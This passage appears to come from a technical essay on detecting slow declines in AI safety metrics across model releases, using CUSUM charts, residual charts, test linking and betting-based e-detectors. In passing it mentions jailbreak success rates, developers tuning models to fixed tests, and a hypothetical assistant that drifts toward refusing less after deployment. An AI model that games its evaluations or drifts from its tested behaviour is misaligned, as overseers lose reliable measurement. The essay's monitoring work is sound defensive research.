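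For individual passes and failures, Mousavi and Reynolds improved on a higher limit by making each score depend on the previous result as well as the current one. With a baseline failure rate of 1%, a target of 2.5% and a correlation of 0.20, a failure adds 0.916 after a pass but only 0.056 after another failure. The second failure is weak evidence of a rise because the first made it more likely. With in-control ARLs of about 17,000 results, the chart with adjusted scores detected the rise after 510 results on average, compared with 626 for the ordinary chart with a raised limit.

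Another way to reduce dependence is to leave more time between measurements. Mousavi and Reynolds mention a 1990 scheme by Bhat and Lal that takes samples far enough apart to count as independent. If monthly reports have φ = 0.5, quarterly ones have a correlation of 0.5³, or 0.125. But discarding two of every three reports slows detection. For the same time between false alarms, the quarterly chart takes about 30 months to detect a 1 SE shift, compared with 25 for the monthly chart with a wider limit. Averaging reports in batches uses all the data but removes less of the dependence. The averages of consecutive four-report batches still have a correlation of about 0.21, and the chart can raise an alarm at most once per batch.

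Spacing out tests makes more sense for a developer who tests daily, because the extra results may add little information. The average of thirty daily results with φ = 0.9 is about as precise as the average of 2.3 independent results. The quick detection calculated earlier for daily testing therefore requires each day's errors, not just its prompts, to be independent of the previous day's.

### Charts on the residuals

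The third remedy is to predict each report from the one before and to chart only the prediction error, or residual:

*r*ₜ = *z*ₜ − φ*z*ₜ₋₁.

If the model and φ are right, the residuals of an unchanged metric are independent, so an ordinary CUSUM chart with its usual limits works again.

The drawback is that when the metric gets worse and stays worse, the residuals show the full change only once. Suppose the metric's true level jumps by *s* and stays there. At the first report after the jump, the prediction still rests on the old level, so the residual rises by the full *s*. From the second report on, the prediction is higher by φ*s*, so the residual is higher by only (1 − φ)*s*. In the running example with φ = 0.5, the failure rate rises from 2% to 2.44%. The first residual is 0.44 points too high on average, but the model then predicts 2.22%, so each later residual is only 0.22 points too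 high. Engineers call this forecast recovery, and *Monitoring Autocorrelated Processes* (Tang, 2011) describes it as leaving a limited window in which to catch the shift.

The residuals' standard deviation is also smaller, at √(1 − φ²) times that of the reports, which makes up for part of the loss. The next table shows how much of a 1 SE shift remains. The delays come from Siegmund's formula, for a chart tuned to the later residuals with an in-control ARL of 938 reports. They ignore the different size of the first residual.

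| φ | Later residuals move by (SE of a report) | The same, relative to residual noise | Delay (reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.73 | 4 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 91 |

At φ = 0.5, charting residuals detects the shift after 25 reports, the same delay as charting the original reports with a wider limit. The delays match because each dependent report contains only about a third as much evidence of a lasting shift as an independent one, and computing residuals doesn't add any. Lu and Reynolds found that CUSUM charts of the original observations worked as well as CUSUM charts of residuals unless the autocorrelation was high and the shift large. There is therefore little reason to prefer residuals for monitoring slow drift, and the original reports are easier to explain.

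In Chin's simulations, all the charts had an in-control ARL of about 500. The best residual charts detected a step of size 0.5 after 28 observations when φ was 0, but took 354 when φ was 0.9. That is close to useless, since the charts raise an alarm after about 500 observations even without a shift. Cuscore charts are designed to detect a large first residual followed by small ones. For a step of size 4 at φ = 0.9, a Cuscore chart took 8 observations and an EWMA chart took 29. For the step of 0.5, the Cuscore chart was slightly slower than the EWMA chart, at 376.

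A gradual trend also shrinks in the residuals. If a metric worsens by *d* per report, the residual at report *t* moves by (1 − φ)*dt* + φ*d*, so its slope is only (1 − φ)*d*. With *d* = 0.1 SE, φ = 0.5 and no noise, a residual chart with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 raises an alarm at report 21 instead of report 15. By then the metric has worsened by 2.1 SE instead of 1.5.

*Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) notes that if φ is known and constant, the problem reduces exactly to the independent one, and correlation is "completely irrelevant". This appears to contradict the discussion above because the paper models a gradual change, not a jump. In its model, each new result inherits a fraction φ of the last deviation and then receives a constant extra push. With φ = 0.5 and a push of 0.5 SE, the metric worsens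 by 0.5 SE, then 0.75, then 0.875, and approaches 1 SE. Every residual moves by the full push from the first report onwards, so Moustakides's proof of optimality carries over to CUSUM on the residuals. A decline may well build up this way when each model descends from the last. However, the push is only half the size of the eventual decline, so the chart isn't any quicker than the table suggests.

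### Telling drift from autocorrelation

All three remedies require a value for φ, and a short series gives a very imprecise estimate of it. The standard error of an estimate from *n* reports is about √((1 − φ²)/*n*). With 12 reports and a true φ of 0.5, the standard error is 0.25, so the estimate could plausibly fall between 0 and 1. Narrowing that range to 0.4–0.6 would take about 300 reports, or 25 years of monthly reporting. This uncertainty matters a great deal because the variance of a long sum is 1.7 times what it would be for independent reports at φ = 0.25, and 7 times at φ = 0.75. Chin lists sensitivity to errors in the fitted model among the most serious shortcomings of these charts.

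Drift biases the estimate of φ upward because high reports tend to follow high ones, and low reports low ones, just as they do under positive autocorrelation. If 12 reports each come out exactly 0.1 SE worse than the last, with no noise, a line predicting each report from the one before fits perfectly. Each prediction is the last value plus 0.1, the estimated φ is 1, and every residual is zero. Because the fitted line already includes the drift, a chart of the residuals will never raise an alarm, however long the decline continues.

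Drift raises the estimated φ less when the reports are noisy. With 1,000 prompts per report and independent sampling errors, a drift of 0.1 SE per report over 12 reports raises the estimate by less than 0.1. With 16,000 prompts, the same drift is 0.4 SE per report, and the estimate is typically between 0.4 and 0.5 even though the errors are still independent. The analyst would then subtract nearly half of each deviation as if it were noise carried over from earlier reports. This problem is worst in long or precise series, where drift should be easiest to find.

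The textbook method, which Wieringa specifies, is to estimate φ and the baseline from a period when nothing was wrong. This is hard for safety metrics because the analyst would have to know that the metric was stable before she had a chart to check it with. Setting φ too low also causes problems. If she assumes φ = 0 when it is really 0.9, she can mistake an ordinary disturbance, which takes six or seven reports to shrink by half, for the start of a decline.

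Information from outside the series can help more than further analysis of it, and the most useful is probably a repeat test of an old model. A stored model can't drift, so if its score rises along with the new model's under the same judge, the change is in the measurement. If only the new model's score rises, the change is in the model. People could also regrade a sample of old and new answers to check whether the judge's leniency had changed.

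The models' lineage is another clue to the cause of a decline. An inherited weakness should follow the line of descent and disappear when the developer trains a new base model from scratch. A decline caused by something else, such as commercial pressure to refuse less, would probably continue in the new model. Developers know which model descends from which and when they applied each training fix, but outsiders often don't. In Anthropic's September table, for instance, the order of release may not be the order of descent.

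Even when φ is known, the analyst has to decide which dependence to remove. Factory engineers treat ordinary carry-over as part of a healthy process, but a weakness inherited from an earlier model affects users for as long as it lasts. If a model complies with more harmful requests for six releases and then recovers, an alarm during that time is false only in the statistical sense that the long-run mean hasn't changed. It therefore makes sense to correct for persistence in the judge but not in the model, whereas a residual chart fitted to the published series removes both.

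## When the model or the test changes between reports

A CUSUM chart assumes that all its numbers come from one process, measured in one way. In a factory, that usually means the same machine and the same gauge, but the model and the test behind a safety metric rarely stay the same for long. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) lists what a score depends on besides the model: the version of the test, the way the tester prompts the model, the computing budget, the judge and the date. A change in any of these can move the metric even if the model stays the same.

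Suppose a developer switches to a stricter judge that adds 0.5 points to the 2% metric. The chart behaves as if the true rate had risen to 2.5%, and with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 it raises an alarm after about nine reports. If the new judge is 0.5 points more lenient and the model gets 0.5 points worse in the same release, the two changes cancel and the chart registers neither. Several small revisions to the judge in the same direction look like a gradual trend in the true rate.

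### Changes in the test

Real judges can differ by much more than half a point. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety testing, compared two judge models on the same 190 responses. GPT-4o labeled 12.1% of them as complying with a harmful request, and GPT-5.2 labeled 4.7%. A developer that switched its judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 between two reports would seem to have cut its failure rate by more than half.

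A change in the test may shift different models' scores by different amounts, so subtracting a fixed difference may not correct for it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a jailbreak experiment in which a rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the order. Keeping the same judge doesn't fully solve the problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,442 human-verified samples and found them only slightly better than chance, on average, at scoring adversarial attacks. A reported rise in attack success may therefore only mean that a new attack produces answers that the judge wrongly counts as harmful.

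Tests can also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-5 that recent models passed almost every prompt in its standard test for disallowed content, so the test had become "relatively saturated" and no longer gave a useful signal of small changes. A model can get much worse at handling difficult requests and still pass a test made of easy ones. OpenAI therefore introduced a harder set, built around cases that its existing models handled badly.

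Building a test from old failures makes later results look better. Suppose a model always fails 100 prompts in a large pool and fails another 200 half the time. In one run it fails about 200 prompts, and the developer turns those into a new test. On the new test, the same model fails the 100 hard prompts again but only about 50 of the others, so its failure rate falls from 100% to 75% without any change in the model. A new model with different weak spots would probably do better still. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol's lower refusal rate on its fixed set of jailbreaks is expected, since the attackers wrote those prompts to defeat earlier models. Part of Astra's lead on that test may come from the choice of prompts, and that lead could hide a small decline.

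Metric definitions also change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) used the share of outputs that did not break policy as its main metric for disallowed content. The Astra card, published four weeks later, used a "safe completion rate" that covers the model's actions as well as its responses. Both cards say that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable, because policies, graders and datasets change over time.

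### Changes behind the same name

The same model name can refer to different versions. In August, OpenAI used a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and the July version in its coding and work products. When OpenAI's cards compare a new model with older ones, they use figures for the older models' latest versions, which may differ from the figures published at launch. An analyst who charts these figures as if they described the original releases gets the history wrong.

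Dai, Lurie and colleagues built AI Watchman, a public system that repeatedly tests OpenAI and DeepSeek models on more than 400 social issues and records what the models refuse to discuss. The researchers found evidence that this tracking can reveal changes in company policy, including unannounced ones. The tracking alone can't show whether a company changed the model or a filter around it.

### An audit of twelve model generations

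Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, measured how far scores move when one generation of a model replaces another. They tested three successive generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, all openly available models with at most 12 billion parameters. Each of the 12 models answered 200 fixed items from each of five benchmarks under three prompt wordings, for a total of 180 evaluations and about 36,000 answers.

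Fan and colleagues estimated how far scores would move by chance. They pooled each line's results across its three generations, as if nothing had changed, and simulated new scores 5,000 times at the pooled rates. The average difference between neighbouring generations in these simulations was 2.22 percentage points, and one simulation in a thousand gave an average above 3.30. The real average was 8.00 points, 3.6 times the simulated average. It was still 7.68 points when they left out the transitions in which the model's size had changed.

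Of the changes between generations, 47.5% were declines. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%. Gemma's score on BBQ, a test of social bias, rose from 30.3% to 65.0% in one generation. By the usual formula, each score has a standard error (SE) of about 2 points, so the average change between generations was about 4 SE. With changes that large at every release, a CUSUM chart would be unlikely to detect a decline of 0.1 SE per release.

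The audit is weaker evidence about safety than its benchmark names suggest. Only TruthfulQA was close to its standard form. XSTest normally checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, but here the models had to label a text as toxic or harmful, which tests their judgement and not their behaviour. Fan and colleagues also ran compressed versions of the models. They kept no results for individual items, so they could not calculate paired differences. Their reference treats all answers as independent, so they present the ratio of 3.6 as descriptive and not as a significance test. Moderate errors in the reference would not close the gap, but scores for today's much larger commercial models may move more or less than these.

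### Changes in developers' safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do about the results. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 pairs of successive frameworks from seven developers. For eight of the pairs, the developer had published some account of the revision. Those pairs contained 392 material changes, such as changes to a commitment's scope, threshold or strength. The developers' accounts did not disclose 252 of these changes (64%) by a strict standard, which requires the account to show which way the commitment moved. By a lenient standard, which also accepts a mention of the general type of commitment, they did not disclose 118 (30%).

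Across all 12 pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Some of these changes directly affect a control chart. In December 2025, xAI's framework required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, an honesty test, before deployment. The June 2026 version replaced this number with a qualitative criterion, and xAI published no account of the change. An analyst who had set an alarm line at 50% to match the requirement would no longer have a reason for it. Anthropic used to require a comprehensive assessment once a model was notably more capable, with a fourfold increase in effective computing power as one trigger. It dropped that rule and now issues risk reports every three to six months, which affects how many data points an analyst gets.

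Developers also sometimes replace a framework file without giving it a new version label. Zhu found nine such cases, and two of the changes in those files were material. Both were in Meta's framework, and one narrowed the range of models it covers.

Zhu studied frameworks rather than test definitions and left out system cards, so this evidence about metrics is indirect. Zhu used a language model for the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. By the strict standard, weakened commitments went unidentified more often than strengthened ones (70% against 52%), but by the lenient standard the rates were nearly equal (33% and 30%). The evidence that commitments change is therefore stronger than the evidence that developers identify weakened commitments less often than strengthened ones.

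### Linking an old test to a new one

When a test changes, an analyst can continue the series by linking, which means running the old and new tests on the same model and using the difference in scores to convert one scale to the other. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that a link needs anchors, either items in both tests or test-takers who take both. Stored models are convenient anchors because an analyst can run any number of tests on them.

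Suppose a developer revises the prompts behind the 2% metric. Before retiring the old set, it runs its current model on 1,000 prompts from each set. The model fails 20 of the old prompts (2.0%) and 32 of the new ones (3.2%), so the new test appears to be 1.2 percentage points harder. The analyst subtracts 1.2 points from every later result and continues to compare the results with 2%.

The two rates have SEs of 0.44 and 0.56 points, so the link has an error of

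√(0.44² + 0.56²) ≈ 0.71 points.

A later report on 1,000 of the new prompts has its own error of 0.56 points. The correction raises its total error to √(0.56² + 0.71²), or about 0.90 points, and makes its variance 2.6 times as large.

The link's error is the same in every later report, so it acts like a mistake in the baseline rather than ordinary noise. The table below shows how the chart behaves when the link is wrong by its typical error in either direction. It uses Siegmund's formula with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, scaled to the noise of a single new report.

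| Prompts per test in the linking run | Typical link error (points) | In-control ARL if later reports look too bad | Delay for a 1 SE rise if later reports look too good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 7 | 12,000 |
| 4,000 | 0.36 | 23 | 73 |
| 16,000 | 0.18 | 93 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 0.07 | 335 | 13 |

A linking run the size of an ordinary report is therefore almost useless for detecting small drift. The developer would have to run many more prompts than usual, but only once per test change.

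Overlap between the tests makes the link more precise. If the developer replaces only 200 of the 1,000 prompts, the results on the other 800 cancel out of the difference. Suppose the model fails 4 of the 200 old prompts and 16 of their replacements. The difference is still 1.2 points, but its standard error falls from 0.71 to 0.43 points. If the judge changes, the developer can have both judges grade the same stored answers. In the *MUSE* comparison, the judges disagreed about compliance on 14 of the 190 responses, always in the same direction. That shift of 7.4 points has a standard error of about 1.9 points, compared with 2.8 if each judge had graded a separate sample.

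The analyst could also skip the link and restart the chart with 3.2% as the new baseline. The error is then only 0.56 points, but any earlier decline becomes part of the baseline.

Running one model on both tests shows the gap between them only at that model's failure rate. Suppose a model fails 2% of the old test and 3.2% of the new one. The new test might add 1.2 points to every failure rate, or it might multiply every rate by 1.6. If the rate on the old test would then have risen to 2.5%, the new test will show 3.7% in the first case and 4.0% in the second. To find out which rule holds, the developer needs results from several models with different failure rates.

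Costa tried this with two versions of a test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The test estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete half the time. For the seven models with results on both versions, the slope on a logarithmic scale was 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A doubling on the old version therefore corresponds to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. A constant conversion factor would have given a slope of 1. With so few models, the comparison could reliably detect only slopes that differ from 1 by about 25% or more. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 23 to 31 shared models, which is more than most developers could supply from their recent releases.

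Developers already do some of this. On 22 September, OpenAI noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests and published Astra's results on the new versions, which lets outsiders link the old and new results through one model. Anthropic's September card listed several earlier models' results on the updated tests. Rerunning every model in the series on the new tests removes the need for a link, provided the developer has kept each model exactly as it was at launch.

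### Keeping one test unchanged

A developer can avoid most links by running the same prompts, with the same judge and instructions, on every release, alongside any newer tests. The prompts have to stay private. *LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that fixed public tests are vulnerable to contamination, where test items end up in a model's training data, and to developers tuning their models to the test. Contamination would lower the measured failure rate and could cancel out a real decline in safety.

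A private set can still become too easy. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses a fixed set of anchor prompts, calibrated for difficulty on a panel of models. If a new model falls outside the panel's range, too few of the prompts are near the limit of what it can handle, and its position on the scale becomes uncertain. The paper proposes generating new prompts near that limit and placing them on the old scale, which is another form of linking. A developer can delay the need for this by including prompts of widely varying difficulty from the start.

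### One chart for each version

Another option is to start a new chart for every model version and test that version repeatedly while it is in use. Since the model itself shouldn't change, an alarm points to some other change, such as a new filter, a different judge or an unannounced update. The developer would need to publish an exact version identifier with every result, as Fan and colleagues recommend, and each chart would need its own baseline.

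Versions may not last long enough for separate charts to work. OpenAI published safety information on GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, and its list of cards includes two updates to that information in October, one dated the 29th. A standard chart takes about ten reports to detect a 1 SE shift, so daily tests could work if each version lasted at least two weeks, while monthly tests might miss a version altogether. Separate charts also can't detect a slow decline from one version to the next, so an analyst looking for that drift still needs a chart that runs across versions.

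If models begin to learn from their users, there will be no separate versions to chart. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that learns to refuse less because users who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate purpose. CUSUM is designed to detect this kind of slow drift, but it would need continual tests of the deployed system. The article suggests requiring a new evaluation once a model has moved more than a set amount from its tested state.

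### Recording changes in advance

All of these methods work better if the analyst knows when the model or the test changed. A developer could publish a dated notice before each change of prompts, judge or scoring rule, giving the expected effect on the metric and the size of the linking run. Tests change so often that a developer could otherwise explain away almost any alarm afterwards by pointing to some revision. The notice lets the analyst apply the correction before she sees the next result.

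When a developer corrects a published figure, an analyst should recalculate the chart from the corrected report onwards, because *C* carries the error forward. For example, OpenAI revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a health test, 19 days after publication because it had configured the test wrongly.

Current law requires less than this, even for safety frameworks. According to Zhu, California requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, and the EU's code of practice asks for a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Neither requires a list of every changed commitment. Zhu proposes such a list, with the direction of each change, and says a marked-up copy of the old text would also do. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions, but not for its largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0. For a safety metric,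 the equivalent would be a list of every prompt added or removed, which a developer could publish as coded identifiers to keep the prompts private.

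## Change detectors that assume less about the data

The corrections for dependence described so far all need a number that the analyst can't get from a short series, such as φ or the size of the judge's error. With a newer family of detectors, she only has to set an upper limit on how often an unchanged model fails, not describe how its results are distributed.

### A bet against the baseline

Imagine a gambler who doubts the claim that "the failure probability is at most 2%, given everything seen so far". Before each prompt she bets part of her money on a failure, at odds that would be fair if the probability were exactly 2%. Let *x* be 1 if the model fails and 0 if it passes. The prompt then multiplies her money by

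*L* = 1 + *b*(*x* − 0.02),

where *b* is between 0 and 50 and sets the size of the bet. At *b* = 50, a single pass would leave her with nothing.

If the true probability of failure is *q*, the factor averages 1 + *b*(*q* − 0.02), which is at most 1 whenever *q* is at most 2%. Even if she chooses a new *b* before every prompt, using all earlier results, she can't expect a profit while the claim is true. If the claim is false, she can bet so that her money tends to grow exponentially. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) calls this principle "testing by betting".

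Her wealth, starting from one dollar, is an e-process, which means that it is never negative and that, if the claim is true, its expected value when she stops is at most 1, whatever stopping rule she uses. If the claim is true, the chance that her wealth ever reaches 100 dollars is at most 1%.

With *b* = 0.25/0.98, about 0.255, a failure multiplies her money by 1.25 and a pass multiplies it by 0.995. These are the likelihood ratios 0.025/0.02 and 0.975/0.98, whose logarithms are the scores in the Bernoulli CUSUM. Ramdas and colleagues explain that when the alternative is a single known distribution, the likelihood ratio is the bet that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. The gambler therefore weighs each result exactly as the Bernoulli CUSUM does, but she can set her alarm threshold without assuming independence.

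### A new dollar for every prompt

A single e-process tests whether the claim was false from the start. To detect a later change, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, give the gambler a new dollar before every prompt, which she bets from then on. Her total wealth follows the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion:

*M*ₙ = *L*ₙ × (*M*ₙ₋₁ + 1), starting from *M*₀ = 0.

If she counts only the dollar that has grown most, she gets the CUSUM version:

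*M*ₙ = *L*ₙ × max(*M*ₙ₋₁, 1).

Both are e-detectors, which means that under the claim, the expected value of *M* at any stopping time τ is at most the expected value of τ. This holds because she receives one dollar per prompt and can't expect any of those dollars to have grown by the time she stops, so her expected wealth is at most the expected number of prompts.

If she raises an alarm when *M* reaches 1/α, her wealth at the alarm is at least 1/α, so the expected number of prompts before a false alarm is also at least 1/α. The threshold is therefore a guaranteed minimum for the in-control ARL, and she doesn't need a run-length table or a simulation to find it.

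She can also update once per report, adding one new dollar each time. The factor for a report is then the product of its 1,000 individual factors, which she can calculate from the number of failures. On the invented series of twelve reports used earlier, her wealth is 1.31 dollars after the four unchanged reports, 225 after the eleventh and 645 after the twelfth. With a threshold of 260, she raises the alarm at the twelfth report, as the earlier charts did. The CUSUM version has reached only 179 by then.

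### Which kinds of dependence are allowed

The proof requires only that the failure probability, given all earlier results, stays at or below 2% until the real decline begins, so the results need not be independent. For example, if a developer overcorrects, as in an earlier example, the true rate may move between 1% and 2% in response to the last report. The results then depend on each other, but the guarantee still holds without any estimate of φ. Shin and colleagues note that the guarantee also requires no assumption about the date of the change, which may even depend on earlier results.

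Clustered failures are harder to handle because an average failure rate of 2% doesn't limit the chance of failure on each prompt to 2%. In Mousavi and Reynolds's mildest case, the average rate was 1%, but the chance of a failure immediately after another was 6%. A gambler who wanted a guarantee for every prompt would have to set her limit at 6%, which would leave her with no guarantee of ever detecting a rise in the average from 1% to 2.5%.

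If the analyst updates once per report, the guarantee holds even when a fixed set of prompts has very unequal failure probabilities, provided that those probabilities average at most 2% and the prompts fail independently of each other within a report. If related prompts fail together, the analyst can bet on the report's overall failure rate instead, because the betting formula works for any bounded number. The guarantee then requires only that the next report's expected failure rate, given the earlier reports, is at most 2%.

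This protection slows detection. Even with *b* close to its maximum of 50, a report with 25 failures multiplies her money by only about 1.25, compared with 1.81 when she bets on each prompt. By a rough calculation, she then needs about 20 reports to detect a rise to 2.5%.

### What the guarantee costs

The next table compares ordinary CUSUM charts with e-detectors that guarantee an average of at least 260,000 prompts or 260 reports between false alarms. The charts have a similar in-control ARL. Thresholds are in dollars, so the Bernoulli CUSUM's limit of 5, which is a logarithm, becomes *e*⁵, or about 148. The last two columns are approximations that assume independent results and 1,000 prompts per report.

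| Detector | Threshold | In-control ARL at exactly 2% | Delay at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CUSUM, every prompt | 148 | 280,000 prompts | 6,900 prompts |
| CUSUM e-detector, every prompt | 260,000 | 510 million prompts | 19,500 prompts |
| Shiryaev–Roberts e-detector, every prompt | 260,000 | 280,000 prompts | 7,700 prompts |
| Ordinary CUSUM, every report | 45 | 280 reports | 7 reports |
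| CUSUM e-detector, every report | 260 | 1,600 reports | 10 reports |
| Shiryaev–Roberts e-detector, every report | 260 | 490 reports | 8.5 reports |

The CUSUM e-detector needs nearly three times as many prompts as the ordinary chart to detect a drift because its threshold is far higher than independent data would require. It guarantees an average of at least 260,000 prompts between false alarms, but on independent data the average would be about 510 million. An analyst who knew the results were independent could lower the threshold, which would make the e-detector the same as the ordinary chart.

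The Shiryaev–Roberts version has almost no such slack. When the failure rate is exactly 2%, its in-control ARL equals its expected wealth at the alarm, which is only slightly above the threshold when the analyst updates after every prompt. This version then needs about 12% more prompts than the ordinary CUSUM to detect the rise. With one update per report, it takes about a report and a half longer, and roughly half of that extra delay comes from having fewer false alarms than the guarantee requires. Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts version when the analyst can't calculate a tighter threshold, since it never raises the alarm later than the CUSUM version at the same threshold.

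### When the size of the decline is unknown

The bet of 0.255 is best for a rise to exactly 2.5%. A gambler who doesn't know the size of the rise can split each dollar between several values of *b*, and the combined wealth is still an e-detector. Picking the most profitable *b* afterwards generally isn't valid. If she splits the money equally between three bets, she ends up with at least a third of what the best of them would have earned alone. At a true rate of 2.5%, detecting the rise then takes at most about 1,900 extra prompts.

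Shin and colleagues tested such a mixture on simulated yes-or-no data whose rate rose from 50% to 60%, with a target ARL of 500. They set up the mixture to detect any new rate between 51% and 99%. The worst average delay was 91 observations for a CUSUM chart designed for the true new rate, with an exactly calibrated threshold, and 124 for a method that repeatedly estimated the new rate from the data. The Shiryaev–Roberts mixture's worst average delay fell between the two, and the mixture was often faster than the CUSUM chart when the change came late.

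They also applied the method to the results of the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team. They tested the claim that the team would lose by at least one point on average, given its earlier games, with a threshold that guaranteed at least 1,000 games between false alarms. The Shiryaev–Roberts version raised an alarm on 10 March 2015, in the season when LeBron James returned to the team. The CUSUM version, with the same threshold, didn't raise one until 6 February 2016. A single well-known turnaround is weak evidence of typical delays, but it illustrates how such a high threshold can delay the CUSUM version.

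### Protection against early false alarms

*Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) gives an extreme example of early false alarms, in which a rule raises an alarm at the first observation with probability one half and otherwise waits until the seventh. Its ARL is 4, yet half of its users get a false alarm immediately.

With an e-detector whose alarm threshold is *B*, the chance of a false alarm within the first *t* updates is at most *t*/*B*. For monthly reports and a threshold of 260, that is at most 12/260, or 4.6%, in the first year and 23% in the first five years. If the analyst decides along the way how long to keep monitoring, a similar limit applies, with the expected number of updates in place of *t*.

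Ramdas also proved the converse, that any alarm rule with this more flexible protection is equivalent to raising an alarm when some e-detector crosses a threshold. An analyst who wants this protection can therefore consider only e-detectors without ruling out a better rule. The proof doesn't require the data to be independent or to follow a particular distribution.

The protection limits how quickly a detector can react at the start. Ramdas compares two charts with an ARL of 100 for a shift of one standard deviation. One has a 10% chance of a false alarm at the first observation, and if the shift is present from the start, it detects it at that observation 39% of the time. No e-detector with the same guarantee can exceed 9.2%. The riskier chart has to be stricter afterwards, and its worst-case delay is 11.5 observations, compared with 10.8 for the other chart. An analyst who suspects that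 a decline has already begun may reasonably prefer the riskier chart, for the same reason she might give a CUSUM a head start.

The gambler can also receive her dollars for each prompt collected instead of each calendar period. The limit on false alarms then depends on the expected number of prompts, even if the developer changes its testing schedule in response to earlier results. This suits system cards, which come out at irregular intervals.

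### When the baseline is unknown

All of these detectors need the 2% limit in advance. A different method uses confidence sequences to compare early results with recent ones. A confidence sequence is a series of ranges, one calculated after each observation. With probability 1 − α, all of the ranges contain the true value, so the analyst can check them as often as she likes.

Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, calculate one confidence sequence forwards from the first observation and another backwards from the latest. The forward sequence settles around the old level and the backward one around the new level. When the two ranges no longer overlap, the analyst raises an alarm. The in-control ARL is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2, so a guarantee of 260 reports requires α ≈ 0.0019.

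This method needs a long stable history. The paper's formula for normal data with known noise gives rough delays for detecting a rise from 2% to 2.5% in reports of 1,000 prompts. After 100 stable reports, the ranges typically separate about 50 reports after the rise. After only 24 stable reports, the forward range is still so wide that separation would take hundreds of reports. With a known baseline, the same formula gives a delay of about 17 reports. Shekhar and Ramdas point out that every method needs some stable history, because none can realistically distinguish a change right after the first observation from no change at all.

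A backward sequence also typically requires independent observations, because its proof has to work in reverse time order. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, remove this requirement by starting a new forward sequence at every observation and raising an alarm when no single value lies in all the current ranges. This doubles the guaranteed ARL to about 1/α and keeps the same upper bound on the delay, though that bound still requires the results after the change to be independent.

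Saha and Ramdas (2026) apply betting to the same problem in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*. "Non-partitioned" means that the analyst doesn't have to specify beforehand which distributions count as normal and which as changed. She runs a separate Shiryaev–Roberts detector against every possible constant baseline and uses the smallest total, so she raises an alarm only when no constant baseline fits the data. The method has the same guarantees on the ARL and on early false alarms as other e-detectors.

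The detector responds to improvements as well as declines, so an alarm may be good news. Under suitable conditions its delay approaches the theoretical optimum, but the stable period before the change has to be long compared with the logarithm of the target ARL. The main results also assume independent results from one unchanging distribution until the change. A harmless movement between 1% and 2%, which the 2% limit allows, would count as a change here. (An appendix covers one kind of dependence, in which each yes-or-no result depends on the previous one.)

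### Which declines are detectable

Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, proved that, for independent data, no detector with a guaranteed ARL of γ can have a worst-case average delay much below log γ / *D* when γ is very large. Here *D* is the evidence per observation against whichever permitted baseline is hardest to distinguish from the new distribution. They also built a betting detector for bounded data that reaches this limit. For pass-or-fail results, *D* is the same as for a CUSUM designed with both rates known, so as γ grows, the extra delay from not knowing the new rate becomes a negligible fraction of the total delay.

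Dividing by *D* doesn't give the minimum number of prompts an actual chart needs. For γ = 260,000 and a rise to 2.5%, the formula gives about 21,000 prompts, three times as many as the ordinary CUSUM needs.

*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) establishes which changes can be found by detectors whose chance of a false alarm within *n* observations is at most *n*/γ. Such detectors can find every change in a given class, with a delay that grows only with log γ, if and only if there is a list of events such that every changed distribution makes at least one of them more likely than any unchanged distribution could. The list may be infinite, but each event must depend on a fixed number of observations.

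With a 2% limit, the gambler needs only one event to bet on, which is that the model fails the prompt. If the failure rate is constant and above 2%, she will eventually detect the rise. She is not guaranteed to detect a rise from 1% to 1.9%, even though the failure rate nearly doubles, because 1.9% is still within the limit.

### The assumptions that remain

The limit therefore determines which declines the analyst can find, and it has to allow for measurement error as well as the model's behaviour. In an earlier example, the judge's reaction to each model shifted the metric by about 0.37 points, and 80% of the shift carried over to the next report. If the judge marks one report too harshly by that amount, the expected failure rate in the next is about 2.3%, even though the model hasn't changed. Raising the limit to 2.4% would cover most such reports, but detecting a rise to 2.5% would then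 take about 80 reports instead of 8.5.

The test prompts also have to stay the same. If a developer adds harder prompts that push the failure probability above 2%, the gambler makes money just as she would if the model had become worse. She would still need the linking runs and advance notices described in the previous section.

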